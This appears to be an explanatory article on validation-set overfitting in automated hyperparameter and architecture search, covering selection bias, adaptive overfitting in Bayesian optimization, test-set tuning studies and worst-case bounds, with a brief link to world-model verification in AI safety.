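# Validation-set overfitting by automated hyperparameter and architecture search

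## Validation sets, automated search and the question about world models

Validation-set overfitting occurs when someone tries many versions of a machine-learning model, scores each on the same held-out data and keeps the one with the best score. That score tends to overstate how well the model performs on new data. Statisticians have long known about this effect, and it also occurs when people tune models by hand. Automated tuning produces much more of it, because a program can try hundreds of versions and score each one on the same few hundred examples.

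### Training, validation and test data

A model can do well on its training examples just by memorizing them, so researchers need other examples to judge it. They usually divide the data into three sets. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, did this with the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark table of 48,842 people from US census records. The task is to predict from facts such as age and occupation whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 1,000 rows for training, 500 for validation and the remaining 47,000 or so for testing. Researchers fit each model on the training rows, then compare the candidate models on the validation rows and pick one. They use the test rows only after making that choice, to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new people.

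Validation scores from 500 rows are noisy. If a classifier is right about 85% of people in general, its accuracy on 500 randomly drawn rows will typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points. On 47,000 rows the typical error is under 0.2 points, so a test set that large is good for checking validation scores.

A held-out test set only works if nobody chooses anything by test score, and that rule is easy to break. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited Orcetra, their own tool for AutoML (software that selects and tunes machine-learning pipelines automatically). Orcetra had come first on 57.1% of 513 datasets against two established tools, but its search loop had been scoring every candidate on the test rows and reporting the best result. When they corrected the procedure and re-ran a subset of the datasets, Orcetra's win rate on that subset fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Most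 of the drop occurred because Orcetra had also used more computing time than its rivals; choosing by test score accounted for 4.8 points.

Holdout validation scores every candidate on one fixed validation set. *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off in this method, because rows used for validation can't be used for training. Too few training rows make the scores too pessimistic about a model that will eventually be trained on all the data, while too few validation rows make the scores noisy. A common rule of thumb is to use two thirds of the data for training.

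k-fold cross-validation gets more out of the same rows. One cuts the data into k parts of about equal size and trains k times, leaving out a different part each time. Each model gets a score on the part that was missing from its training, and the candidate's score is the average of the k results. With ten folds, every row helps to train nine models and to judge one. The average is steadier than a single holdout score, though less steady than ten independent validation sets would make it, because the training sets overlap. It also costs ten trainings per candidate. Schröder and colleagues trained 6.6 million pipelines in all, and the cost still limited their ten-fold experiments to four of their 64 datasets. And if the folds stay the same throughout a search, the search is still consulting the same data over and over.

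### Hyperparameters and the search loop

Training sets a model's parameters, such as the weights in a neural network. Hyperparameters are choices that must be made before training starts. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, give the example of a program that labels product reviews as positive or negative. Its hyperparameters include whether to ignore very common words, whether to count phrases of two and three words as well as single words, and how heavily to penalize large weights, on a scale from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. These choices matter a good deal. In an experiment that Franceschi and colleagues recount, Yogatama and colleagues tuned such choices for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, and it reached 91.56% accuracy on reviews of electronics. Two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, reached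 91.58% and 92.22%.

One complete setting of all these choices is a configuration. In a broad search, the configuration includes the choice of learning algorithm. Schröder and colleagues searched over 17 classifiers and eight ways of rescaling the data, along with several other components, most of which had hyperparameters of their own. Nobody can try every configuration in a space that large. Each trial means training a model from start to finish, which can take over two hours on a single rented machine for a mid-sized image network. A search therefore has a budget, T, the number of configurations it may evaluate.

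Bischl and colleagues describe a common loop behind the various search methods:

1. Propose a configuration.
2. Train a model with that configuration on the training data.
3. Query the validation set, that is, compute the model's error on it.
4. Record the configuration and its error.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the configuration with the lowest recorded error.

The methods differ mainly in step 1. Random search draws each configuration without regard to the earlier scores. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the recorded scores and uses it to propose a configuration that either looks promising or lies in a region where the predictions are very uncertain. This method tuned AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The difference matters for overfitting because the validation data affect only the final choice in random search, while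 in Bayesian optimization they also affect which configurations are tried.

At any point in the loop, the configuration with the best validation score so far is the incumbent. In notation close to that of Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_T$ be the configurations in the order of their evaluation and $\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda)$ the estimated error of configuration $\lambda$ on the validation data. The incumbent after t steps is

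$$\lambda_t^{*} = \arg\min_{\lambda \in \{\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_t\}} \widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda),$$

the minimizer of the estimated error among the first t configurations. The search returns $\lambda_T^{*}$. By construction the incumbent's validation error can only fall or stay level as t grows. Its test error is under no such constraint. Here is a search with T = 4 and invented numbers:

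| Step t | Validation error of $\lambda_t$ | Test error of $\lambda_t$ | Incumbent after step t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0% | 15.6% | $\lambda_1$ |
| 2 | 14.2% | 14.3% | $\lambda_2$ |
| 3 | 15.2% | 14.9% | $\lambda_2$ |
| 4 | 13.8% | 14.6% | $\lambda_4$ |

Someone running this search for real would have the validation column only, plus a single test figure at the very end.

### Meta-overfitting and its two parts

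Meta-overfitting is the test error of the selected configuration minus its validation error:

$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \mathrm{test}(\lambda_t^{*}) - \widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_t^{*}).$$

In the table, it comes to 14.6 − 13.8 = 0.8 percentage points at the end of the search. Ordinary overfitting happens when training fits the parameters too closely to the training rows. The prefix "meta" in "meta-overfitting" refers to the level above, where the search fits the configuration too closely to the validation rows.

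Schröder and colleagues divide the gap into selection-based overfitting, which comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, and adaptive overfitting, which comes from using earlier scores to propose later configurations. In adaptive overfitting, the proposals drift toward configurations that happen to suit the particular validation rows. Random search can produce only selection-based overfitting.

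A search can choose well despite a positive gap. Schneider and colleagues point out that the validation error mainly serves to rank configurations, and the ranking doesn't change if the error is too low by the same amount for all of them. In the table, the ranking is affected too, because $\lambda_4$ replaced $\lambda_2$ as the incumbent despite having a higher test error. Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning. Measuring how inflated the score is may therefore reveal little about whether the search made a worse choice, and vice versa.

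### The puzzle

Some reported gaps are large. After 250 steps of Bayesian optimization with holdout validation, Schröder and colleagues found that the selected configuration's test accuracy was lower than its validation accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points on 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 points on 19 datasets with more classes. They detected the adaptive part of the gap in 41 of these 48 datasets.

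Researchers who compete on a public benchmark run a similar loop by hand. They train a model, look up its score on the shared test set, read about the models that scored higher, and design the next one. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, people had reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*). Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for overfitting by collecting new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Models scored lower on the new images overall, but each point of improvement on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. If years of competition had fitted the models to the old images, those gains should have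 shrunk on the new ones. A follow-up study examined about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, describe it as showing little evidence of substantial meta-overfitting, but *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) says that several of its analyses do indicate overfitting.

Automated searches are reported to overfit their validation sets, while years of human reuse seem to have done much less damage. But the evidence on automated search is mixed. Schröder and colleagues found adaptive overfitting in only 3 of 16 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compared several search methods over 200 steps and found little sign of adaptive overfitting, since the distance to the best known result shrank almost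 in parallel on validation and test data. Studies also disagree about whether longer searches overfit more. According to Schneider and colleagues, Schröder's team found that adaptive overfitting grows with the number of steps in Bayesian optimization, whereas an earlier study of 17 datasets by Fabris and Freitas found no significant correlation between the number of steps and meta-overfitting. When Schneider's team reanalyzed published searches, excluding runs in which tuning hardly helped, they found no overtuning in roughly 60% of runs and severe overtuning in about 10%.

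The mildest result comes from a study that deliberately tuned on the test set. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and compared choosing among the same 30 random configurations by validation score and by test score. Choosing by test score raised the reported test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language dataset, and it hardly changed the ranking of architectures. They call this gain "adaptive overfitting", a wider use of the term than Schröder's, since random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose new configurations. They note that a method that learns from earlier scores could produce larger gaps.

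The two bodies of evidence differ in more than whether machines or people did the search. A validation set of 500 rows is a hundredth the size of ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images, so for classifiers of equal accuracy the chance error in a single score is ten times larger. This may explain part of the contrast. Detailed evidence is needed to tell how much remains after accounting for set size, the number of queries and how candidates are proposed.

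The answer bears on AI safety because some proposals would check an AI system's plans against a model of the world before anyone acts on them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that checks the modelled effects against the specification. An optimizer searching for plans that pass this check may query the world model many times, much as a tuning program queries its validation set, and could settle on plans that pass because of the model's errors. A world model can also be wrong in ways that no amount of extra data from the same source would reveal, which is a different defect from the noise in a 500-row validation set. The question is whether a strong optimizer querying a world model would behave more like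 Bayesian optimization on a small validation set or more like the researchers who spent years on ImageNet.

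## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

In random search, earlier scores don't influence which configurations are tried next, but the winner's validation score is still too good, because picking the best is enough to cause this. Suppose a search evaluates T configurations that all have the same true error μ. Their validation errors will still differ, because some configurations happen to do better than others on the particular 500 rows. The configuration with the lowest validation error is the luckiest one, and its luck doesn't carry over to new people.

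### The expected maximum

Let s be the standard deviation of a single validation error. With a few hundred rows, validation errors follow a bell curve closely enough that one can write

$$\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_i) = \mu + sZ_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, T,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Let $m_T$ be the expected value of the largest of T such variables. The bell curve is symmetric, so the smallest of them lies $m_T$ below zero on average, and

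$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_i)\right] = \mu - s\,m_T.$$

The winner's true error is μ, the same as every other configuration's. Its expected meta-overfitting is therefore $s\,m_T$, all of which comes from selection.

A short argument shows how $m_T$ grows. For any positive number a,

$$\exp(a\,m_T) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(a \max_i Z_i\right)\right] \le \sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[\exp(aZ_i)\right] = T\exp(a^2/2).$$

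The first inequality holds because the exponential function curves upward, and the second because the largest of T positive terms can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives $m_T \le (\ln T)/a + a/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $a = \sqrt{2\ln T}$, which yields $m_T \le \sqrt{2 \ln T}$. The exact value is somewhat below this bound for realistic T, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 very slowly as T grows.

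For a classifier with accuracy p and n validation rows, $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With an accuracy of 0.85 and 500 rows, s is about 1.6 percentage points. The last three columns give the resulting bias in percentage points.

| T | $m_T$ | $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ | 500 rows | 500 rows, errors correlated at 0.75 | 50,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
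| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.62 |

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't fitted to any study. Schröder and colleagues measured a gap of 3.3 points after 250 steps, which happens to fall in the same range, but their searches were Bayesian and their configurations were far from equal.

The size of the validation set affects the bias much more than the length of the search does. Going from 30 configurations to 10,000 doesn't quite double the bias, and about 3.6 times as many validation rows would cancel the increase. Going from 500 rows to 50,000, the size of ImageNet's validation set, cuts the bias to a tenth however many configurations are tried. Under these assumptions, trying 10,000 configurations on 50,000 rows produces less bias than trying 30 on 500.

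### Shared rows and unequal candidates

The independence assumption fails in a real search because every configuration is scored on the same validation rows. If those rows happen to include many people whose income is hard to predict, all the scores drop together. This shared shift changes the winner's score but gives no configuration an advantage, so only the noise that differs between configurations affects which one is selected.

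With the same correlation ρ between every pair of errors, one can split each error into a shared part and a private part:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_i) = \mu + s\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i\right),$$

where C is one standard normal variable common to all configurations. C averages out to zero, so the bias is $s\sqrt{1-\rho}\,m_T$. At ρ = 0.75 the square root is one half, which halves every figure in the table. A correlation that high is not far-fetched. Two classifiers that are each right about 85% of people would have it if one was right and the other wrong on about 32 of the 500 rows. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 128. (Models that people train for the same public benchmark tend to make similar mistakes, which matters for how well those benchmarks have held up.)

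Real candidates also differ in true quality. Suppose their true accuracies are spread around 85% with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, the same as the noise, which is again independent. The winner of 250 then scores about 6.4 points above the average candidate. Half of that lead is luck, so the score is 3.2 points too high, but the configuration is still 3.2 points better than one picked at random. If the differences in quality are much larger than the noise, the truly best configuration wins most of the time and little of its lead comes from luck.

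T should include every variant whose score someone looked at before choosing, so it is harder to determine than the formula suggests. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing the data, such as different treatments of missing values, without realizing that this is also tuning, and then don't report it or allow for it. Because $m_T$ rises fastest at the start, forgotten tries matter most in small searches. Someone who remembers 5 candidates but looked at 30 will underestimate the bias by more than 40%. In an automated search of 10,000, a few dozen extra tries by hand hardly change the bias.

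An experiment by Rao, Fung and Rosales, in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation. An Experimental Evaluation*, comes close to the equal-quality case. They generated 100 examples and assigned the labels by coin flip, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. They then scored up to a million randomly generated learning algorithms by leave-one-out cross-validation, which is k-fold cross-validation with a single example in each fold. The table lists the best accuracy they found beside 50 + 7.6 × $m_T$.

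| Algorithms tried | Best cross-validation accuracy | 50 + 7.6 × $m_T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 69.0% | 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 10,000 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| 100,000 | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 85.6% | 87.0% |

The 7.6 was fitted, so only the shape of the curve is evidence for the formula. The shape fits very well up to 100,000 algorithms, and the figure for a million comes from a single trial. The constant is also larger than the 5-point standard deviation that a fixed classifier would have on 100 fresh coin flips. Leave-one-out scores were evidently noisier, probably because the hundred trainings share almost all their data and tend to go right or wrong together. Testing on every row therefore doesn't guarantee the precision that the number of rows would suggest.

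### Early work on noisy selection

Ng (1997), in *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, called warnings about this problem "folklore" and cited papers by the statistician John Tukey from 1949 and 1953. Ng added an explanation of how the overfitting occurs and the surprising result that a hypothesis (here, a trained model) with a higher cross-validation error can be a better choice than one with a lower error.

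In the calculation above, choosing the classifier with the lowest validation error was at worst harmless. Ng was concerned with validation data partly corrupted by noise, where that choice could do harm. Suppose 50 of 500 validation labels are wrong. A perfect classifier disagrees with those 50 labels, so its validation error is 10%. Any classifier with an error of 8% must agree with at least ten of the wrong labels, so it is wrong about those ten people. In a large enough pool, some classifier will do this by luck, and choosing the lowest validation error will then select it over the perfect one.

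Ng's remedy, the LOOCVCV algorithm, estimates how well the best of n hypotheses would really perform for various values of n, and looks for the n beyond which a larger pool stops helping. It then picks a hypothesis from the corresponding percentile of the validation scores rather than the top. In Ng's experiments, which covered one domain, this consistently beat picking the hypothesis with the lowest validation error, even with fairly large validation sets. Schneider and colleagues add that the algorithm can be too conservative when the data are less noisy.

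Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, asked which property of a validation score matters for choosing well. Write $G(\lambda)$ for a configuration's true error and $g(\lambda; D)$ for its estimate from a finite sample D. The expected squared error of the estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_D\left[(g - G)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_D[g] - G\right)^2 + \mathbb{E}_D\left[(g - \mathbb{E}_D[g])^2\right].$$

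The first term is the squared bias, which measures how far off the estimate is on average. The second is the variance, which measures how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. People had often recommended leave-one-out cross-validation because it has almost no bias. Cawley and Talbot replied that selection only requires the lowest estimate to fall near the lowest true error. A constant bias doesn't change the ranking, but an unbiased estimate with high variance may have its minimum almost anywhere. Variance that all configurations share, like the common term C above, doesn't affect the choice either.

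They showed the effect of variance on artificial data, where they could compute the true error. They trained kernel ridge regression, a classifier that labels a new point by its similarity to the training points, on a fixed set of 256 examples with many combinations of two hyperparameters. Then they drew 100 validation sets of 64 examples each. Averaged over the 100 sets, the validation errors formed nearly the same surface as the true errors, with one clear minimum. On individual sets, the surface was rough and could have several minima, and the selected models ranged from far too simple to far too complicated. With validation sets of 256 examples, the selected settings clustered much more tightly around the best one.

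Their best-known experiment tracked the classifier's error at each step of tuning. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and tuned the classifier on each by reducing its four-fold cross-validation error. The average cross-validation error fell throughout, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly climbed. So the tuning eventually made the models worse, which can't happen in the equal-quality calculation. Unlike in random search, each step of the optimizer started from the results of earlier ones, so the experiment mixes selection with adaptation.

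Cawley and Talbot also looked for the effect on thirteen real datasets with between 140 and 1,300 training examples. They compared a version of the classifier that measures similarity with one width for all input features and a version with a separate width for each. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. In practice it was significantly better on only one dataset, the largest, while the simple version was significantly better on most of them. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible version got the better cross-validation score but a test error of 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Schneider and colleagues consider this real-data evidence limited, and because it compares two search spaces, it doesn't show whether any single search got worse as it went on. Still, choosing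 the version with the better cross-validation score on the heart-disease data would have raised the test error by about six points, so the harm there went beyond an inflated score.

### Tuning on the test set

Fregonara and colleagues directly measured the gain from picking the best test score on modern neural networks. They used five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a small synthetic benchmark called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks that involve deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), or whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). On each benchmark, they ran eight architectures 30 times each.

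Each run used a new random split of the data. The training set was drawn with replacement from the whole pool, and the examples not drawn were divided into two equal halves, one for validation and one for testing. Each run then trained 30 models, each with a random configuration, and recorded their accuracy on both halves. The winner by validation accuracy was $\lambda_{\mathrm{val}}$, and the winner by test accuracy was $\lambda_{\mathrm{test}}$. Because both were chosen from the same 30 models, any difference between them can come only from which half was used to choose them. With eight architectures, five benchmarks, and 30 runs for each combination, this produced the 36,000 models.

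The quantity they report is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{test}}(\lambda_{\mathrm{test}}) - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{test}}(\lambda_{\mathrm{val}}),$$

the extra test accuracy that comes from having chosen by test accuracy. They call it the "adaptive overfitting gap", although random search rules out adaptive overfitting in Schröder's sense. It isn't meta-overfitting either, because meta-overfitting compares one configuration's scores on two datasets, while Δ compares two configurations' scores on one dataset. Δ can never be negative, whereas meta-overfitting can be negative in an unlucky run.

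The averages are still comparable because the two halves are the same size and chance alone decides which is which. The best of 30 scores therefore has the same expected value on either half, so the expected value of Δ equals the expected meta-overfitting of an ordinary validation-tuned search with the same 30 configurations. We can therefore compare the Delft gaps with $s\,m_{30}$, the bias that 30 equally good configurations with independent errors would produce at each benchmark's average accuracy.

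| Benchmark | Examples in each half | Mean gap, by architecture (points) | $s\,m_{30}$ (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.47 | 48.3% |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.20–0.85 | 1.8 | 20.0% |
| MRPC | about 750 | 0.99–1.58 | 2.7 | 12.9% |
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 0.72–1.56 | 3.7 | 41.2% |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.26–2.81 | 4.2 | 25.8% |

Averaged over architectures, the gaps are between a quarter and a half of the calculated figure. Shared rows and real differences in quality should produce a shortfall like this. The last column supports the same explanation. In nearly all the runs with no gap, the two rules had picked the same configuration, because one of the 30 was good enough to rank first on both halves. On CIFAR-10 this happened in almost half of the runs.

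The team also checked whether choosing by test score changed the quality of the chosen models. They took the configurations selected on CIFAR-10 and scored them on 2,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had collected. Configurations chosen by validation score averaged 86.16%, and those chosen by test score averaged 86.12%. Choosing by test score had therefore raised the reported number without producing a better or noticeably worse model. Choosing by accuracy on the 2,000 new images gave 86.55%, a gain of about 0.4 points, compared with 0.12 points for the same method on 11,040 images. The gain grew by roughly as much as one would expect from using a smaller set.

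When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test half, the ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent architectures swapped places, but those pairs were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, well within the variation between runs. The top architecture never changed. They acknowledge that this holds only if everyone tunes on the test data equally. On MRPC, the second-placed architecture scored 87.13% when tuned on the test half, higher than the leader's 86.23% without such tuning.

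They also stress that the mean gap was smaller than the standard deviation between runs for 35 of the 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark. This comparison is a little too reassuring, because variation between runs raises some scores and lowers others, so it averages out over repetitions, while the test-tuned score is always the higher one.

To test whether the short search explained the small gaps, they repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations per run and enlarged the validation and test sets to 10,000 examples each. By the formula, the longer search raises the expected maximum by 23%, and the larger sets divide the noise by about 3.7. Both rules picked the same winner in 16 of 30 runs, similar to the earlier experiment, where 17 of 30 runs had no gap. Frequent agreement therefore isn't limited to small sets and short searches, but the experiment can't isolate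 the effect of a longer search because the set sizes changed too.

Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's other limits. They tested no regression tasks, and 30 runs per architecture leave wide margins of error. Each gap reflects a single search, whereas a public benchmark guides the choices of many research groups over years. Above all, random search exploits a test set only weakly. When they trained and tuned models directly on the test halves, every architecture reached between 98.9% and 100% accuracy. Choosing the best of 30 random configurations by test score closed at most 9.6% of the distance between the validation-tuned accuracy and that ceiling.

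## How Bayesian optimization adapts to the validation set

Bayesian optimization uses each validation score to decide which configuration to try next, so a score that is high or low by chance can affect which configurations are tried as well as which one is selected.

### From recorded scores to the next configuration

A Bayesian optimization program first evaluates a few starting configurations. It then fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts a configuration's validation error from its settings. Training the real classifier may take minutes or hours, while the surrogate can make thousands of predictions in seconds. For each untried configuration λ, the surrogate gives a predicted error $\mu(\lambda)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(\lambda)$ that measures the prediction's uncertainty.

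Many programs use a Gaussian process as the surrogate. It provides the uncertainty directly, but it works best with continuous settings, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of recorded scores. Schröder and colleagues used SMAC3, a program that fits a random forest (a collection of decision trees grown with some randomness). The average of the trees' predictions serves as μ and their spread as σ. The spread is only a rough measure of uncertainty, but random forests work well with choices between algorithms and with settings that exist only for some algorithms.

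An acquisition function then combines μ and σ into one number that says how worthwhile a trial would be. SMAC3 used expected improvement, the average amount by which the new error would fall below the incumbent's error b, with any result above b counted as zero. If the prediction follows a bell curve,

$$\mathrm{EI}(\lambda) = \sigma\left(\gamma\,\Phi(\gamma) + \varphi(\gamma)\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{b - \mu}{\sigma},$$

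where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ its density. Suppose the incumbent's error is 14.2%. The surrogate predicts 14.0% for configuration A, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and 15.0% for configuration B, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Expected improvement is 0.25 points for A and 0.46 for B, so the program tries B even though its predicted error is worse than the incumbent's. It trains a model with B, scores it on the validation set, adds the result to the record and refits the surrogate.

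### How the surrogate learns accidents

A validation error is the sum of the configuration's true error and an accident, the amount by which these particular rows make it look better or worse:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda) = \mathrm{true}(\lambda) + a(\lambda).$$

Bayesian optimization fits its surrogate to validation scores, which combine each configuration's true performance with chance error from the particular validation set. Similar configurations produce similar models, which make mistakes on many of the same rows, so their chance errors are correlated. If these errors were unrelated, the surrogate would smooth most of them away by averaging over neighbouring configurations. The calculation for random search showed that correlated errors make it harder for one candidate to win by luck alone, but in Bayesian optimization they also do harm, because they form a pattern that the surrogate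 can learn.

Suppose two families of classifiers both misclassify 15% of people in general. By chance, the first family makes five fewer mistakes than expected on the 500 validation rows, so its validation error is 14%. After a few dozen trials, the surrogate predicts an error of about 14% for the first family and 15% for the second, and the search proposes more members of the first. Each of them has a validation error one point too low, even before the best one is selected. Further trials on the same rows will show the same difference, since it exists on those rows.

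True differences in quality reach the surrogate in the same way, which is why the method works. If one family were five points better, a one-point difference due to chance would rarely mislead the search. The danger is greatest once the search has found a good region and the remaining differences are small. Schröder and colleagues cite an example from Nguyen and colleagues, who tuned a classifier on two datasets of about 200 cases and found that Bayesian optimization could settle on sharp peaks in validation performance that didn't carry over to new data.

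### The worst case

For configurations fixed in advance, there is a simple limit on how misleading the scores can be. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that one average of n independent results strays far from its expected value, with the union bound, which adds up that chance over all T configurations:

$$\Pr\left[\text{some } |\widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_t) - \mathrm{true}(\lambda_t)| > \varepsilon\right] \le 2T\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n).$$

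With T = 250 and n = 500, the probability is at least 95% that every validation error is within 9.6 percentage points of the corresponding true error. Solving for ε shows that this margin scales as $\sqrt{(\log T)/n}$. Blum and Hardt prove that no method of estimating the best configuration's error can beat this rate in every case.

The calculation is not valid if $\lambda_t$ depends on earlier scores. The reason can be shown with a tree of possibilities, which Blum and Hardt use in another proof. A classifier's score on n rows can take n + 1 values, so the second configuration could be any of n + 1, depending on the first score. The third could be any of $(n+1)^2$, and so on. A guarantee has to cover every configuration the search might have tried, and for the last step alone there can be $(n+1)^{T-1}$ of them. In the formula for ε, this replaces log T with roughly T log n. The error bound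 then grows as $\sqrt{T/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. For 250 queries on 500 rows, the bound is above 100 percentage points, so it provides no guarantee.

One might suspect that the bound is merely crude. Blum and Hardt show otherwise with an attack on a prediction contest, in which contestants submit a list of labels and see the share that is correct. For labels that are either 0 or 1, it works like this:

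1. Submit T random labelings and record their scores.
2. Keep the labelings that were right on at least half the rows.
3. Label each row by majority vote among the labelings kept.

On 500 rows, the attacker keeps about 130 of 250 random labelings, and those kept are right about 51.7% of the time on average. On any given row, the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones by four or five on average, with random variation of about 11, so the majority is right on about 65% of the rows. The average lead grows in proportion to $T$, while the random variation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, which gives the rate $\sqrt{T/n}$. The table compares the majority vote with keeping the best random labeling, calculated for 500 rows with balanced labels.

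| Random labelings | Score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 56% | 65% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 78% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 99% | 50% |

The attacker needs very little adaptivity, because all the random labelings could be fixed in advance and only the final vote uses the scores. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack strongly inflated the public score, but the final entry was right on about half of the other 8,000 labels. The Ladder in the paper's title is a scoring rule that weakens the attack by reporting only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt also cite a more general result that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen queries about n rows of data. For 500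 rows, that is about 250,000 queries.

The next table sets these rates beside measured gaps from Schröder's study, averaged over the 11 two-class datasets with exactly 500 validation rows.

| At T = 250 and n = 500 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{T/n}$, constants omitted | 70.7 |
| Majority-vote attack, calculated | 15 |
| $\sqrt{(\ln T)/n}$, constants omitted | 10.5 |
| Bayesian optimization, measured | 2.0 |
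| Random search, measured | 1.4 |

The 70.7-point figure leaves out the rate's constant, so it isn't a prediction, and it is more than anyone could gain over chance on balanced labels. But even the calculated attack does over seven times as much damage as Bayesian optimization did. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the worst-case bounds apply to an adversary who can tailor each query to the earlier feedback. A tuning program has much less freedom. It can't change its prediction for a single validation row alone, because every model it submits has learned its predictions from the training rows. It also looks for settings with low error in general, and most of what it learns from the scores concerns real differences in quality.

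### Measuring adaptive overfitting

To detect adaptive overfitting directly, one has to separate it from the luck of the winner. Schröder and colleagues ran 250 steps of random search and 250 steps of SMAC3 on each of 64 datasets, and repeated this 100 times per dataset with new random splits. They scored every configuration on the test set as well, without showing the result to the search. Then they averaged the gap over all the configurations proposed at the same step i, one from each repetition j:

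$$\mathrm{MOE}_{\mathrm{avg}}(i) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left[\mathrm{test}(\lambda_{i,j}) - \widehat{\mathrm{val}}(\lambda_{i,j})\right].$$

Meta-overfitting error (MOE) is the gap between a configuration's validation error and its error on new data. If the validation rows played no part in proposing a configuration, this gap is zero on average, however good or bad the configuration is. The average gap should therefore stay near zero at every step of random search. In Bayesian optimization, it should also start near zero and rise only if the proposals become fitted to the validation rows. Selecting a configuration for its low validation error doesn't bias this average, because the average includes every proposal, and most proposals never become the incumbent.

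On the Adult dataset, the average gap showed no trend for random search but rose roughly linearly for Bayesian optimization, reaching about 0.8 percentage points by the end. With ten-fold cross-validation, it still reached about 0.5 points. The validation scores of late proposals were thus inflated by about half the standard error of a single score, even when those proposals were not the best found so far.

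To test for the trend on all datasets, the team computed Spearman's rank correlation between the step number and the gap. This correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. It was positive and significant in 25 of 29 two-class datasets, 16 of 19 datasets with more classes and 3 of 16 regression datasets. It was also significant on all four two-class datasets where ten-fold cross-validation was feasible. The team concluded that adaptive overfitting is common in classification and that regression is highly resistant to it.

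The contrast with regression depends heavily on an unusual significance threshold. Running 29 tests is likely to produce some false positives, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 29, giving 0.0017. The detailed tables in an earlier thesis version by Schröder and colleagues instead use 0.05 raised to the 29th power, or 1.9 × 10⁻³⁸. With the ordinary correction, the correlations are significant for 28 of 29 two-class datasets, all 19 multiclass datasets and 14 of 16 regression datasets. The regression correlations are weak, however, mostly below 0.07, compared with a median of 0.18 for two-class datasets.

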